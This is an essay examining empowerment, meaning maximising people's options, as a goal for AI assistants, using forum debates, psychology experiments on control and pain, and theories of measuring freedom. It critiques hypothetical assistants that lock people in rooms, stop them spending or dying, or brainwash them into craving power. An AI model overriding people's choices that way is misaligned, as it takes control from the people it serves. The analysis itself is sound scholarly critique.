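Because the total is fixed, skill coverage also leaves out anyone for whom every state is bad. Suppose one woman suffers in all four rooms and another is happy in all four. The second woman's life goes better, but no way of dividing a fixed total can represent that difference. The average reward in the theorem measures how well people get the states they prefer, compared with the other available states.

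A defender of empowerment could fairly reply that the assistant should open all four rooms. Her empowerment would then be highest, the average reward would rise to about 0.52, and she could spend nearly every day in comfort. An assistant that can add options without removing any has no reason to keep her in pain. The conflict arises when limited time, money or space forces the assistant to choose which options to provide.

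Another reply is to drop the assumption that goals are spread evenly. Myers and colleagues note that their argument also works under other assumptions about what people want, but then needs a correction term in favour of the states people are more likely to want. In the example, suppose the designer thinks there is some chance that the person wants only comfort, and otherwise knows nothing about her. The comfortable room has the higher average once that chance is above about 17%, and most people would put it far higher for a stranger. Cannell's argument from uncertainty therefore supports the wrong arrangement only if we pretend to know less about people than we do. But a designer who uses this knowledge has told the assistant that pain is probably bad, and empowerment was supposed to work without that information.

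### Useful for welfare, or the same thing as welfare?

Saying that control is useful for most goals is different from saying that people with more control tend to be better off, and both are different from saying that being well off consists in having control. Petrol is useful for nearly every drive, and drivers with fuller tanks may get further on average, but having petrol is not the purpose of driving.

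Cannell's argument gives good support to the claim that control is useful. For control to go along with welfare, a person must also have control over the things that matter to her, know how to use it, and be free to use it up. The woman in the locked room had nearly 4 bits of control, but none over the door. The theorem can't show whether control and wellbeing go together in people's lives, but studies of people can provide evidence.

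Even a strong correlation between control and welfare may break down once an assistant works hard to increase control. Steven Byrnes (2022) makes this objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. Friendship usually makes people more powerful, because friends help each other. But suppose that automatic contracts could manage cooperation better than trust does. An assistant that maximised people's power might then set up the contracts and remove people's feelings of friendship, which would no longer be needed for cooperation. People would be more powerful, but Byrnes thinks they would have lost something that mattered for its own sake.

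Cannell expects a successful design to avoid this. The assistant would directly learn people's short-term enjoyment of fun, beauty and friendship, and its idea of who counts as human would be conservative enough to keep it from changing people very much. Both safeguards may help, but they require the designer to decide which parts of human life an assistant must leave alone, and empowerment doesn't settle that.

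Hardly anyone in the debate says outright that welfare consists in control. Cannell comes closest when he writes that curiosity, status and even fun derive from empowerment. Byrnes pointed out in the comments that this could mean two things. People might want empowerment and learn that fun and status lead to it. Or evolution might have made people want fun and status directly, because ancestors who wanted them gained power and left more children. Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second.

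If that account is right, people want fun and relief from pain for their own sake, not just as means to power. Pain may have evolved because injured animals that ignored their wounds died. But a man with a toothache would want the ache to stop even if it did him no harm. Byrnes concludes that an assistant that maximised people's empowerment would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

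One enthusiastic reader said that being empowered is an end in itself, because it is enjoyable and takes away everyday worries. But he enjoyed power he had won for himself far more than power someone gave him, and compared the two to barely winning a hard video game and playing it with a cheat that makes the player invincible. So even for him, the number of options was not all that mattered, and an assistant that handed him everything at once would raise his empowerment score but spoil much of the pleasure.

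### Saving up for what?

The assistant that guarded ten coins would not let a woman buy a good meal, however long it planned to serve her. Charlie Steiner made the objection more generally in a comment on Cannell's essay. He argued that an AI that wants him to be powerful doesn't care what he would do with the power, and would even oppose his using it, since that would use it up. It might prefer to persuade or alter him to want power for its own sake. He compared human values to rivers that start in different places but, if they all run into the same ocean, can no longer be told apart.

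Cannell answered that an assistant working for someone's long-term power has no incentive to change their long-term goals, because power serves those goals whatever they are. Its incentive, if any, would be to make the person more patient. This is less reassuring for people who want to enjoy the near future.

Suppose a man's savings double every year for ten years and then stop growing, and that he enjoys money only when he spends it. A patient adviser who wants him to enjoy his life tells him to save for ten years, until his savings have grown 1,024-fold, and then start spending. An assistant that maximises his power also tells him to save for those ten years, but then tells him to keep saving. Anyone who watched only the first ten years would conclude, as Cannell does, that maximising power and maximising what the man values come to the same thing.

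Byrnes objects that people seek power in order to trade it for truth, beauty, friendship, love and fun, whereas an AI that wants them to be powerful at every future moment never wants them to make that trade. He adds that the AI would not want them to *want* to make it either, and could foresee that desire while it still had the means to prevent it.

Cannell replied by fixing the date at which empowerment is measured. If an AI were built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048, how they used it in 2049 would not affect its score. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the particular problem he had raised. But a decade of pain would not affect the score either, if it left people just as capable in 2048.

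A fixed date also leaves open how the assistant makes people powerful. Byrnes asked how it would choose between two plans. In one, it spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing her to crave power, so that from Tuesday she gathers resources for herself. If both plans leave her equally powerful, he could not see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. That is probably right in many cases, but the assistant would then avoid brainwashing her because it is inefficient, not because it is wrong.

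Myers and colleagues see a similar danger in their own method. They compare a good assistant to a parent who helps a child make decisions and flourish without imposing a particular outcome. They also note that a couple who have a baby can no longer holiday wherever they like, and say that assistants should not stand in the way of families who want children. The parent in the comparison widens the child's choices partly out of care for the child's flourishing. The assistant aims only to widen choices, so it has no reason to make an exception for a couple who want a baby.

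Byrnes suspects that an AI should aim at human flourishing rather than empowerment. Such an AI could work out that people usually flourish more when they have more power, and it would help them gain power wherever that was so. He thinks that if designers added a good enough account of what people value to Cannell's proposal, the goal of empowerment would become unnecessary or even get in the way.

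### When someone no longer wishes to live

The hardest case came from a commenter, JenniferRM, who imagined deciding after five hundred years of a full and active life that she did not want to go on. She asked what an assistant devoted to her empowerment would do. Cannell replied that if her empowerment were its only goal, it would always aim to keep her from giving up. He added that by then it might have made her so powerful that its goals no longer mattered. An assistant serving all of humanity, he said, might accept some such decisions because they would hardly change humanity's total empowerment.

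JenniferRM answered that a design has failed if she must overpower or bargain with the assistant to get something she might validly want. She wrote that the same objection would apply to any choice that left her with slightly less power than she could have.

When Zhao took up the same case, Cannell counted it in favour of empowerment. He believes an AI that truly served human values would also prevent such deaths. In his view, the wish to die comes from suffering, such as depression or physical pain, and nearly everyone would choose to be free of the suffering and live if they could. Zhao replied that assisted dying is legal in several countries and that he considers it right in some situations.

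Cannell's argument is strong when a person's suffering can be relieved, and the right response is to relieve it. But an assistant that maximises only empowerment would keep the person alive to preserve her options, whether or not it relieved her suffering. JenniferRM's example was also about a person who had lived as long as she wanted to, not one whose suffering could be treated.

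## How closely do control and wellbeing go together in people?

If control is useful for most goals, people who have more of it should usually be better off. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1960s and have good evidence that people want control and often cope badly without it. But in a recent pain experiment, how much people hurt depended far more on what happened to them than on whether they controlled it.

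Most of these studies concern felt control, a person's belief that their actions make a difference, and few measured empowerment. Channel capacity depends on whether the actions actually make a difference. A gambler who blows on the dice feels some control over the roll but has none. A patient can also have control without feeling it, if she doesn't know that the button by her bed calls a nurse.

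### Shocks that an animal can stop

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* cites Martin Seligman's work on helplessness as human support for empowerment, though that work began with dogs. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe the original experiment. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks, at the same moments, as a dog in the first group, but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learnt to escape, as did those that had received none, but the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn.

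Experiments in the 1970s extended the idea to people. The review *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes one in which some people could stop an unpleasant noise by pushing a button, while for others the button did nothing. When everyone could later stop the noise, the second group did not try.

This is strong evidence that control matters in itself, because the animals with and without control went through the same shocks. But the harm continued after control had returned. In the second box, every dog could escape by jumping, so channel capacity was the same for all of them, but the helpless dogs did not jump. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, similarly describes helplessness as a perceived lack of control that can persist when control is possible. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would not detect these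 dogs' helplessness. Effective empowerment, which depends on actual behaviour, would probably be lower for them.

Seligman and Maier first explained helplessness by proposing that the animal learns its actions make no difference. Baratta and colleagues now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged shocks, and that the animal instead learns when it has control. In rats, long exposure to shocks strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which produces the passivity. If the rat can stop the shocks, circuits in the front of its brain detect this and damp the brainstem response. The learning also lasts, since dogs that could stop their first shocks did not become helpless after later shocks that they couldn't stop.

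The revision makes the experience of control look more valuable, because it protects against future harm, but it protects against only some of the damage. Rats that could stop the shocks lost as much of their preference for sugar water, a common measure of whether a rat still takes pleasure in things, as rats that couldn't. They also ran less on their wheels, and their stress hormones rose just as much. Baratta and colleagues conclude that a controllable stress is not simply a less unpleasant one. If people are similar, a woman who can adjust her pain but never end it may be less likely to give up than a woman with no control over hers, but she could get no more joy from her days.

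### Steering a car through noise

The other human evidence that empowerment researchers cite comes from Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013). In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, they calculated the channel capacity of a task and then gave the task to people. Twelve participants steered a car along a winding road on a phone screen by choosing left, right or straight on. They played three versions for two minutes each. In one, the car moved exactly as they steered it. In another, random jolts disturbed it, and the third had both the jolts and a delay of ten time steps, or about 0.3 seconds.

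| Version | Empowerment | People who liked it most | People who liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.58 bits | 9 | 1 |
| Jolts | 0.49 bits | 3 | 4 |
| Jolts and delay | 0.06 bits | 0 | 7 |

Average frustration rose as empowerment fell, and the differences between the versions were statistically significant. But people also left the road more often, which makes the frustration hard to interpret, because jolts and delays both reduce control and make people fail at what they are trying to do. The study did not test whether people would be just as annoyed by failing for another reason, or quite content with poor control over a car that stayed on the road by itself.

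Four people liked the version with only jolts the least, even though it gave them more than seven times as much control as the version with the delay. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith describe its display as more erratic and stressful. The unpleasant display seems to have mattered more to these four people than the extra control.

### Paying to choose

People will also give up money to make their own decisions. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analysed the decisions of 50 people picking the better of two coloured shapes. In some rounds, participants won £10 if they picked the right shape, and in others they lost £10 if they picked the wrong one. Before each choice, they could hand it to a computer adviser whose success rate and fee they knew. The researchers set the fees so that using the adviser was the better bet in half of the rounds.

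Participants handed over the choice in only 29% of rounds. They kept it almost half the time when using the adviser was the better bet, but gave it away only about 5% of the time when keeping it was the better bet. On average, they would give up £3.15 per round to keep control over a possible gain and £4.18 to keep control over a possible loss. Some of this was overconfidence, since they thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time when the true figure was 50%. After the researchers allowed for that, participants would still give up £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Their estimates of how well they were delegating were accurate, so they seem to have known that they were losing money.

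People had no actual control over the money, because the results were random and no shape was better than another. The channel from a person's choice of shape to the money therefore had a capacity of zero bits. People paid for the act of choosing, or for a feeling of control, and an assistant that maximised channel capacity would not have provided either.

Participants would also pay only so much to keep control. In choices about gains, the average participant would let the adviser choose once the adviser's expected return exceeded £8.15, compared with the £5 they could expect from choosing themselves. They valued control as one good among others, whereas an assistant that maximises only empowerment never trades control for a better outcome.

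The same experiment contains a human counterpart to relabelling. In both the gain rounds and the loss rounds, people chose between two shapes, with the same even chance of the better result. The rounds differed only in whether the results were good or bad. All the participants said the gains made them happier, and 96% would rather repeat those rounds. Empowerment is equal in both kinds of round, so it would not capture this difference in happiness.

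Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not ask whether people who kept control felt better for it. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, a brain-scan study, gives a hint that they might. It confirms an earlier finding that the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, responds when people expect to make a choice. The response was weaker in participants with more symptoms of depression. The participants were healthy volunteers, not patients, but the result raises the possibility that people in low spirits get less out of extra choices than others do.

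### Choosing when it hurts

Research on pain comes closest to the case of a woman with a dial that sets how much she hurts, and its findings are mixed. *Neural correlates of control over pain in fibromyalgia patients* gives the usual view that acute pain tends to feel less intense when people can end it themselves. But Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, cite several studies in which control reduced pain, others in which it had no effect, and a few in which it made pain worse.

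They suspected that many experiments had confused control with predictability, since someone who controls a pain usually also knows what is coming. To separate the two, they applied heat to people's forearms at three strengths, adjusted to each person's sensitivity. In some runs participants chose the strength of each burst. In others a computer chose and told them in advance, or chose without telling them. Participants rated each burst from 0 to 100. The average ratings from 59 people were:

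| Heat | Participant chose | Computer chose and told them | Computer chose without telling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9.4 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| Strong | 68.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Control made weak heat hurt less and strong heat hurt slightly more. Habermann and Büchel explain this by how people combine what they feel with what they expect. Someone who doesn't know how strong the heat will be expects moderate heat, which makes weak heat feel worse and strong heat feel milder. Knowing the strength removes most of this error, and choosing it seems to make the expectation slightly more precise. In an earlier group of 54 people, the extra effect of choosing was too small to distinguish from no effect.

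A participant who could choose any of the three heat strengths had log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of control over the next burst, while one who was only told the strength had none. Having that control lowered the rating of weak heat by about 3 points. Receiving weak heat instead of strong, without choosing either, lowered the rating by 55 points. Someone who received only weak heat and had no choice would have had zero empowerment over the pain, but would have hurt far less than someone who chose among all three strengths.

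The rules made participants pick each heat strength five times in every run, so they could choose the order but could not choose to have less pain overall. On average they took the strong heat early and left the weak heat until the end, which Habermann and Büchel attribute to a wish to get the dread over with. So people did use the limited control they had to feel better, as defenders of empowerment would expect.

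Control may reduce distress more than it reduces pain. In the brain-imaging pilot *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Modulation of Pain and Anxiety?*, people who believed they had control felt less threatened and less helpless, but their average pain rating did not change. Half felt less pain with control and half felt more. *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain*, a review, notes that control can reduce the suffering that comes with pain. It adds that people can feel in control when their actions barely affect the outcome, and suggests that treatment might use this. Such a treatment could help a patient without increasing her empowerment.

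### What players look for

Games are convenient for studying control because researchers can record every action and work out what it made possible. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, air and water and combine them to make up to 720 new elements. The researchers scored each element by how many others it could help to make, which is a simple count rather than a channel capacity. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

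Players were more likely to use an element straight after making it if it had a high score, and more likely to go on playing if their latest elements had high scores. But they were more likely to stop if they had made more new elements of any kind in their last two attempts. The preference for high scores disappeared in a version of the game that replaced the familiar names and so gave players no clue to what might combine with what. People evidently look for things that open up further options when they can recognise them. Brändle and colleagues did not ask the players how they felt, and people can spend hours on a game without being happier for it.

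In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculated channel capacity itself. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game of gathering food, making tools and fighting monsters, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal. They used each player's recorded actions to estimate the one-step empowerment of every situation, then added up the results. Adults and children with higher totals also achieved more in the game. The method may produce part of this link, because situations a player had never tried added little to the total, so players who explored more would tend to have higher totals. Again, the researchers did not measure enjoyment or wellbeing.

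Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) did measure how people felt. In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, they studied flow, the state of being absorbed in what you are doing. They drew on empowerment for the idea that flow depends on the mutual information between the means a person uses and the end they pursue. In their main game, players tried to press a key before a tile vanished, and a hit raised their chance of winning money. Players were more absorbed when a hit or miss revealed more about whether they would win.

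Their third experiment, with 244 people, made this compete with money. In all three versions, half the attempts succeeded and won a prize. They differed in what happened after a miss:

| After a miss | Mutual information | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 bit | Lower |
| Always a 2-cent loss | 1 bit | Lower, and about the same |
| Half the time no penalty, half the time a 2-cent loss, with a colour showing which | 1.5 bits | Highest |

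Flow behaved much as empowerment does. It was about the same whether a miss was harmless or cost money, and adding a bad outcome that players could tell apart from the others increased it. Enjoyment did not follow flow exactly, because people enjoyed the mixed version clearly more than the one that always punished a miss, but not significantly more than the one with no penalty. A 2-cent loss is very mild, so we can't infer that people would be happily absorbed in choosing between kinds of serious pain.

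Real control can't explain these results either. In the tile game, the researchers decided in advance which attempts would succeed by making some tiles vanish faster than anyone could react. In another experiment, 397 people played Rock, Paper, Scissors and a simpler guessing game against a computer that chose at random. Nothing they did could change their chance of winning either game, so the channel from their choice to winning or losing had zero capacity in both. They still found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable. By Melnikoff and colleagues' measure, the opponent's hand gave 1.58 bits of information about the result in that game, compared with 1 bit in the simpler one.

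The mutual information had no effect on how absorbed people were when they only watched the tile game, so taking part did matter. The experiments therefore support a link between people's enjoyment and finding out how their own efforts turned out. This is narrower than a link between enjoyment and the number of things a person can bring about.

### When people hand over the choice

*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points out that people give up some freedom of choice to employers and governments in return for security. It adds that psychologists have not reconciled the evidence that people value choice with equal evidence that they can find it undesirable. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choice to depend on the person, the culture and the decision. Some people enjoy comparing health plans, while others find it tiring and are relieved when someone else does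 it. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have the same reason to add options for both groups.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that people were handing decisions to it. By "disempowerment" they meant that a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values. This definition has little to do with channel capacity. Under it, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered, however few options he has.

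The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The team then studied more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a larger share of positive ratings than average. These conversations included some where people asked the assistant to judge their partners, or to write personal messages that they seemed to send word for word.

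When a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had sent messages the assistant wrote sometimes came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me", and these conversations were rated well below average. But conversations in which people had come to believe something false were still rated above average, presumably because the people hadn't noticed.

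Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer, and a thumbs up doesn't measure wellbeing. But their results suggest that people can like giving up a decision at the time and regret it later. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. They also say that safety should come before empowerment for people in an acute crisis, because focusing on empowerment could delay the help a person needs.

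### Pushing control beyond the usual range

Most of these experiments compared little or no control with an ordinary amount. They give good reason to help people out of helplessness, but much less evidence about what happens when a machine keeps adding control beyond that ordinary amount.

The best version of the steering experiment had three actions and 1.58 bits of empowerment. Suppose an engineer replaced those actions with 1,000 settings, each of which moved the car a different and perfectly distinguishable distance. Empowerment would rise to almost 10 bits, but the drivers would still need to do little more than go left, right or straight on, and picking among 1,000 settings might frustrate them more than the jolts did. Nobody has tested this, but the fall in frustration across the three original versions is no reason to expect it to keep falling.

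In everyday life, control and wellbeing may also go together for other reasons. People with many options often have money, good health and friends, and each of these can make life better in ways unrelated to options. An assistant can add options without adding any of these. For example, giving a lonely man a thousand more television channels would increase his empowerment even though he would still be lonely.

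## Should a measure of freedom ignore how good the options are?

A lonely man with a thousand extra television channels has more to choose from, but it's less clear that he has much more freedom. Economists were debating such cases well before anyone proposed an assistant that maximises empowerment. They asked how much freedom of choice a menu offers, where a menu is the set of options open to a person, such as dishes, jobs or ways of life. One early answer ranks menus in the same order as empowerment does in a world without chance, so many of the arguments economists and philosophers have made for and against that answer also apply to empowerment.

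### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, began with three conditions, or axioms, that they thought a ranking of menus by freedom could plausibly meet. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them roughly as follows:

- Any two menus with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
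- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

If menus that tie with the same menu must also tie with each other, only one ranking meets all three conditions, even though each condition sounds harmless. In that ranking, menus of equal size tie, and a larger menu always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

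Suppose an hour can be spent in four ways: swimming, attending a concert, having a tooth drilled, or waiting in a freezing bus shelter. A menu with only the swim gives as much freedom as a menu with only the drilling, because neither offers a choice. Adding the concert to both keeps them equal, so {swim, concert} ties with {drilling, concert}. Likewise, the concert alone ties with the bus shelter alone, and adding the drilling to both makes {drilling, concert} tie with {drilling, bus shelter}. So {swim, concert} ties with {drilling, bus shelter}. Repeating these steps gives the same result for larger menus of equal size.

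The axioms also imply that a choice between the drilling and the bus shelter offers more freedom than the swim alone. Having both options offers more freedom than having only the drilling, which offers the same freedom as having only the swim. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle".

Foster relaxes the axioms one at a time to find which is responsible. If adding a second option need only leave freedom no lower than before, the only other ranking allowed is one where all menus tie. If we also drop the condition about removing shared options, the ranking may count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, a thousand extra channels would add nothing for a man who already had three. But three painful options would still tie with three pleasant ones, because the axiom about single options excludes quality from all these rankings.

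Foster finds the axiom reasonable if we know nothing about the options except that they differ. But he thinks that once we know what someone prefers, defenders of the axiom have to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

### The same ranking in bits

When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so it ranks menus exactly as counting does. It also meets all three axioms. A single outcome gives 0 bits whatever it is, and a second raises the score to 1 bit. Adding one new outcome to each of two menus never changes their order, though it shrinks any gap between their scores, for example from 1 bit for menus of four and two outcomes to about 0.74 bits for menus of five and three.

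The two measures can give different rankings when actions are unreliable. Foster mentions Walter Bossert's criticism that Pattanaik and Xu assume people have complete control, so that nobody gets an unwanted option by accident. Suppose one panel has two buttons that always work. Another has four buttons, each of which produces its intended outcome half the time and otherwise one of the other three at random. Counting ranks the four-button panel higher, but its empowerment is only about 0.21 bit, compared with 1 bit for the two-button panel. Empowerment is the better measure of freedom here, although, like counting, it ignores how good the outcomes are.

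Counting also treats near-duplicates as separate options. Pattanaik and Xu observed that a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, compares a fridge with 50 identical cans of Coke to one with 500, and thinks anyone would have at most a minimal preference for the second. If a person's sensors registered which can she took, her empowerment would be 3.3 bits higher with the fuller fridge.

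In 1996 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring freedom by entropy. If a person is equally likely to choose each option, the entropy of her choice is the logarithm of the number of options, so it gives the same ranking as counting them. If the probabilities describe what people really choose, strong preferences lower the score. Suppose one woman has three options and picks her favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The entropy of her choice is about 0.92 bits. Another woman has three equally painful options and no reason to prefer any of them, so she picks each a third of the time. She scores higher, at about 1.58 bits, even though the first woman has an option she likes and usually takes it.

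### Three bad options

Amartya Sen objected that a choice among three bad options offers less freedom than a choice among three good ones. Counting the options gives both choices a score of three, and empowerment gives both 1.58 bits. Garnett cites Sen's 1990 and 1991 papers, among several works, for the view that a measure of freedom will give counterintuitive results unless it takes some account of what particular freedoms are worth.

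A defender of counting could reply that a person with three bad options is as free as a person with three good ones, only worse off. This is right if freedom means the number of things a person can do, whatever they are. In Sen's approach, however, the freedoms that matter are people's real opportunities to do and be things that they value and have reason to value. Someone who can choose only among a toothache, a headache and a backache has very little of that kind of freedom.

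Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, also criticises standard economic theory for valuing a set of options only by the one the person chooses. On that view, she would be no worse off if every other option disappeared. His counterexample is fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. If someone took the food away, the person fasting would lose something, even though she was not going to eat it.

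Sen thinks that both the quality of a person's options and the presence of options they don't choose matter. He accepts that someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of opportunity.

### What a menu is worth

The economist David Kreps gave a reason in 1979 to value extra options without counting them. People often have to choose a menu before they know what they will want from it. When you book a hotel with both a pool and a library, you may not yet know which you will feel like using. In Kreps's account, a menu M is worth the expected value of the best choice from it:

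V(M) = Σ p(t) × max over x in M of u(x, t)

Here t is a mood or taste the person may turn out to have, p(t) is its probability, and u(x, t) is how much she would value option x in that mood. For each mood, we take the value of the option she would value most, then average these values, weighted by the probability of each mood.

Suppose a woman has to decide today between two plans for tomorrow afternoon. One lets her choose between a swim and a concert, and the other lets her choose among four chores. She is equally likely to be energetic or tired, and she values each activity on a scale from 0 to 10:

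| Menu | Activity | Value if energetic | Value if tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Swim | 8 | 2 |
| Leisure | Concert | 4 | 9 |
| Chores | Clear the gutters | 2 | 0 |
| Chores | Scrub the oven | 1 | 1 |
| Chores | Unblock the drain | 1 | 0 |
| Chores | Sort old receipts | 0 | 2 |

She would choose swimming from the leisure menu if energetic and the concert if tired, so that menu is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. She would clear the gutters or sort receipts from the chores menu, so that menu is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. Kreps's rule therefore ranks the leisure menu far higher. Counting options ranks the chores menu higher, four to two, and so does empowerment, 2 bits to 1.

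Flexibility still has value for her under Kreps's rule. The concert alone would be worth 6.5, so being able to swim instead adds 2 points. Adding all four chores to the leisure menu would not increase its value, because she would never choose them, but it would raise her empowerment from 1 bit to about 2.58. If she already knew she would be tired, the option to swim would add no value under Kreps's rule either. Sen would disagree, because he distinguishes choosing the concert over a swim from having only the concert.

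All of this assumes that she picks what she likes best. Foster notes that more options can make things worse if the person doesn't do the choosing, for example when a mortal enemy chooses or the choice is left to chance. If she picked at random, perhaps because she was confused, the leisure menu would be worth 5.75 on average. Adding the four chores would cut that to 2.5, even though it would triple the number of outcomes she could reach.

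The result also depends on which tastes we think she might have. Foster describes a related rule by Kenneth Arrow, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences a person might turn out to have. When every possible order of preference is equally likely, he notes, Arrow's rule can reduce to counting. We can see why by ranking the six activities from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) in a random order. The average rank of the best option on a menu of k activities is

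7k / (k + 1)

This is about 4.7 for the two leisure activities and 5.6 for the four chores. The chores score higher because we assumed that she is as likely to love unblocking drains as swimming. Myers and colleagues' theorem about effective empowerment rests on a similar assumption, which is why three painful rooms scored higher than one comfortable room.

Counting options is less neutral about people's wants than it appears, because it gives the ranking we would choose if we thought people were equally likely to want any of the options.

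### Freedom valued as such

The political philosopher Ian Carter (1999) argues in *A measure of freedom* that a measure of freedom should leave out the worth of the options. He holds that freedom has "non-specific" value, separate from the value of being free to do any particular thing. The freedom to practise a religion may be worth more than the freedom to cross a particular street, but on his view a person also has reason to want freedom as such, whatever it allows her to do. He considers it a mistake to weight each option by its worth because that would capture only the value of particular freedoms.

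Carter proposes a physical measure instead. He identifies actions by where and when they happen and asks which of them a person could perform together. This is more elaborate than counting the items on a menu, but neither method takes into account whether the actions are worth performing.

Weighting options by how good they are can give strange results. Suppose each good option adds 1 to a person's freedom and each bad one subtracts 1. Someone with three bad options would score −3, and a fourth would lower her score to −4, even if she could ignore it. Someone who could do nothing would score 0 and count as freer than her in either case. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, argues that measures which treat some freedoms as valuable and others as disvaluable lead to a paradox, and that treating each one as either valuable or not creates further problems. Kreps's rule avoids the strange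 results in this example because a bad option she would never choose doesn't change her score.

*The importance of liberty is not in its value*, a reply to Carter, denies that freedom has any value of its own. It argues that freedom matters only because people need it to do valuable things. If that is right, someone who can already choose among three kinds of pain has no reason to be glad of a fourth.

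In the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, people paid to choose between shapes themselves, which gives Carter some support. But people could want to choose even if choosing isn't good for them.

But even if Carter is right, his view doesn't support using freedom as a measure of welfare. He told Annalisa Costella in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021) that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard and don't define it in terms of wellbeing or other values. If freedom is independent of wellbeing, we can't conclude from a high freedom score alone that someone is doing well.

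### Who should judge what is good?

Another argument for neutrality is that whoever judges the options may be prejudiced. Foster imagines a graduate called Jill, who wants to be a civil engineer. Her society considers engineering unsuitable for women and removes it from her options, so she becomes a teacher. An assistant that had learned the same view could remove the option without anyone noticing, and might report that she had lost nothing of value. An assistant that counted options would record the loss of engineering like the loss of any other job.

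Garnett lists five reasons why a state should avoid taking sides on what is good. The state may be mistaken about what is good. People can't really know that their values are right if nobody can challenge them. Everyone can learn from people who try other ways of living. Acting on one's own values is part of a good life. And it is wrong to force people to do things for reasons they reasonably reject.

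These reasons apply well to a widely used AI assistant. You can ask another friend if one has a narrow idea of a good life, but if millions of people relied on one assistant, the same mistake could reach all of them, and fewer people would live in ways that might reveal it.

An assistant might also overrule people while claiming to set them free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* discusses a smoker who drives to a tobacco shop. He is free in the sense that nobody is stopping him, but a craving keeps him from doing what his more rational self would want, so in another sense he is unfree. An assistant that adopted the second view could disable his car and count that as an increase in his freedom.

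The danger is smaller if the assistant uses the person's own values, as Kreps's rule does. It then wouldn't decide for itself whether Jill should be an engineer. But it would have to estimate what she values, and it could get this wrong. How content people seem can also mislead. Sen describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. Judging by his contentment would overlook that he can't move about freely, which a measure of what he is able to do would include.

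These are good reasons for an assistant to be cautious about judging people's lives. But counting options still requires judgement, because someone must decide what counts as a separate option. Garnett discusses Robert Sugden's objection that nobody can decide this without some view of what matters, though Garnett thinks counting still has a place in a neutral measure. He imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers a large choice of fonts and layouts for the licence. Its citizens have many marriage options in one sense, but a gay couple still can't marry, and anyone who objects that fonts don't matter is already judging the options.

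### Respecting choices and maximising options

Several of Garnett's reasons also count against an assistant that maximises empowerment, because they are mainly reasons to let people act on their own values. The assistant locked the door of the painful room only because the woman would have fewer options outside, and she could reasonably reject that reason. The assistant is neutral about pleasure and pain, but it takes a firm position on how much control to give up for something else one wants, which people disagree about. In practice, it overrules her just as Jill's society overruled Jill.

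A person could accept everything Garnett says about neutrality and conclude that an assistant should leave the door alone. Respecting someone's freedom means not interfering with her choices, even a choice that leaves her with fewer options, whereas maximising her freedom can require interfering.

An assistant might also have the power to lock a person in but never use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind husband in a society that permits husbands to frustrate their wives' choices. Philosophers known as republicans say his wife is unfree even if he never interferes, because she remains subject to his power. They could say the same of a person whose assistant can lock her in but currently calculates that an open door scores higher. She has all her options, but only as long as the calculation favors the open door.

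### A measure and a goal

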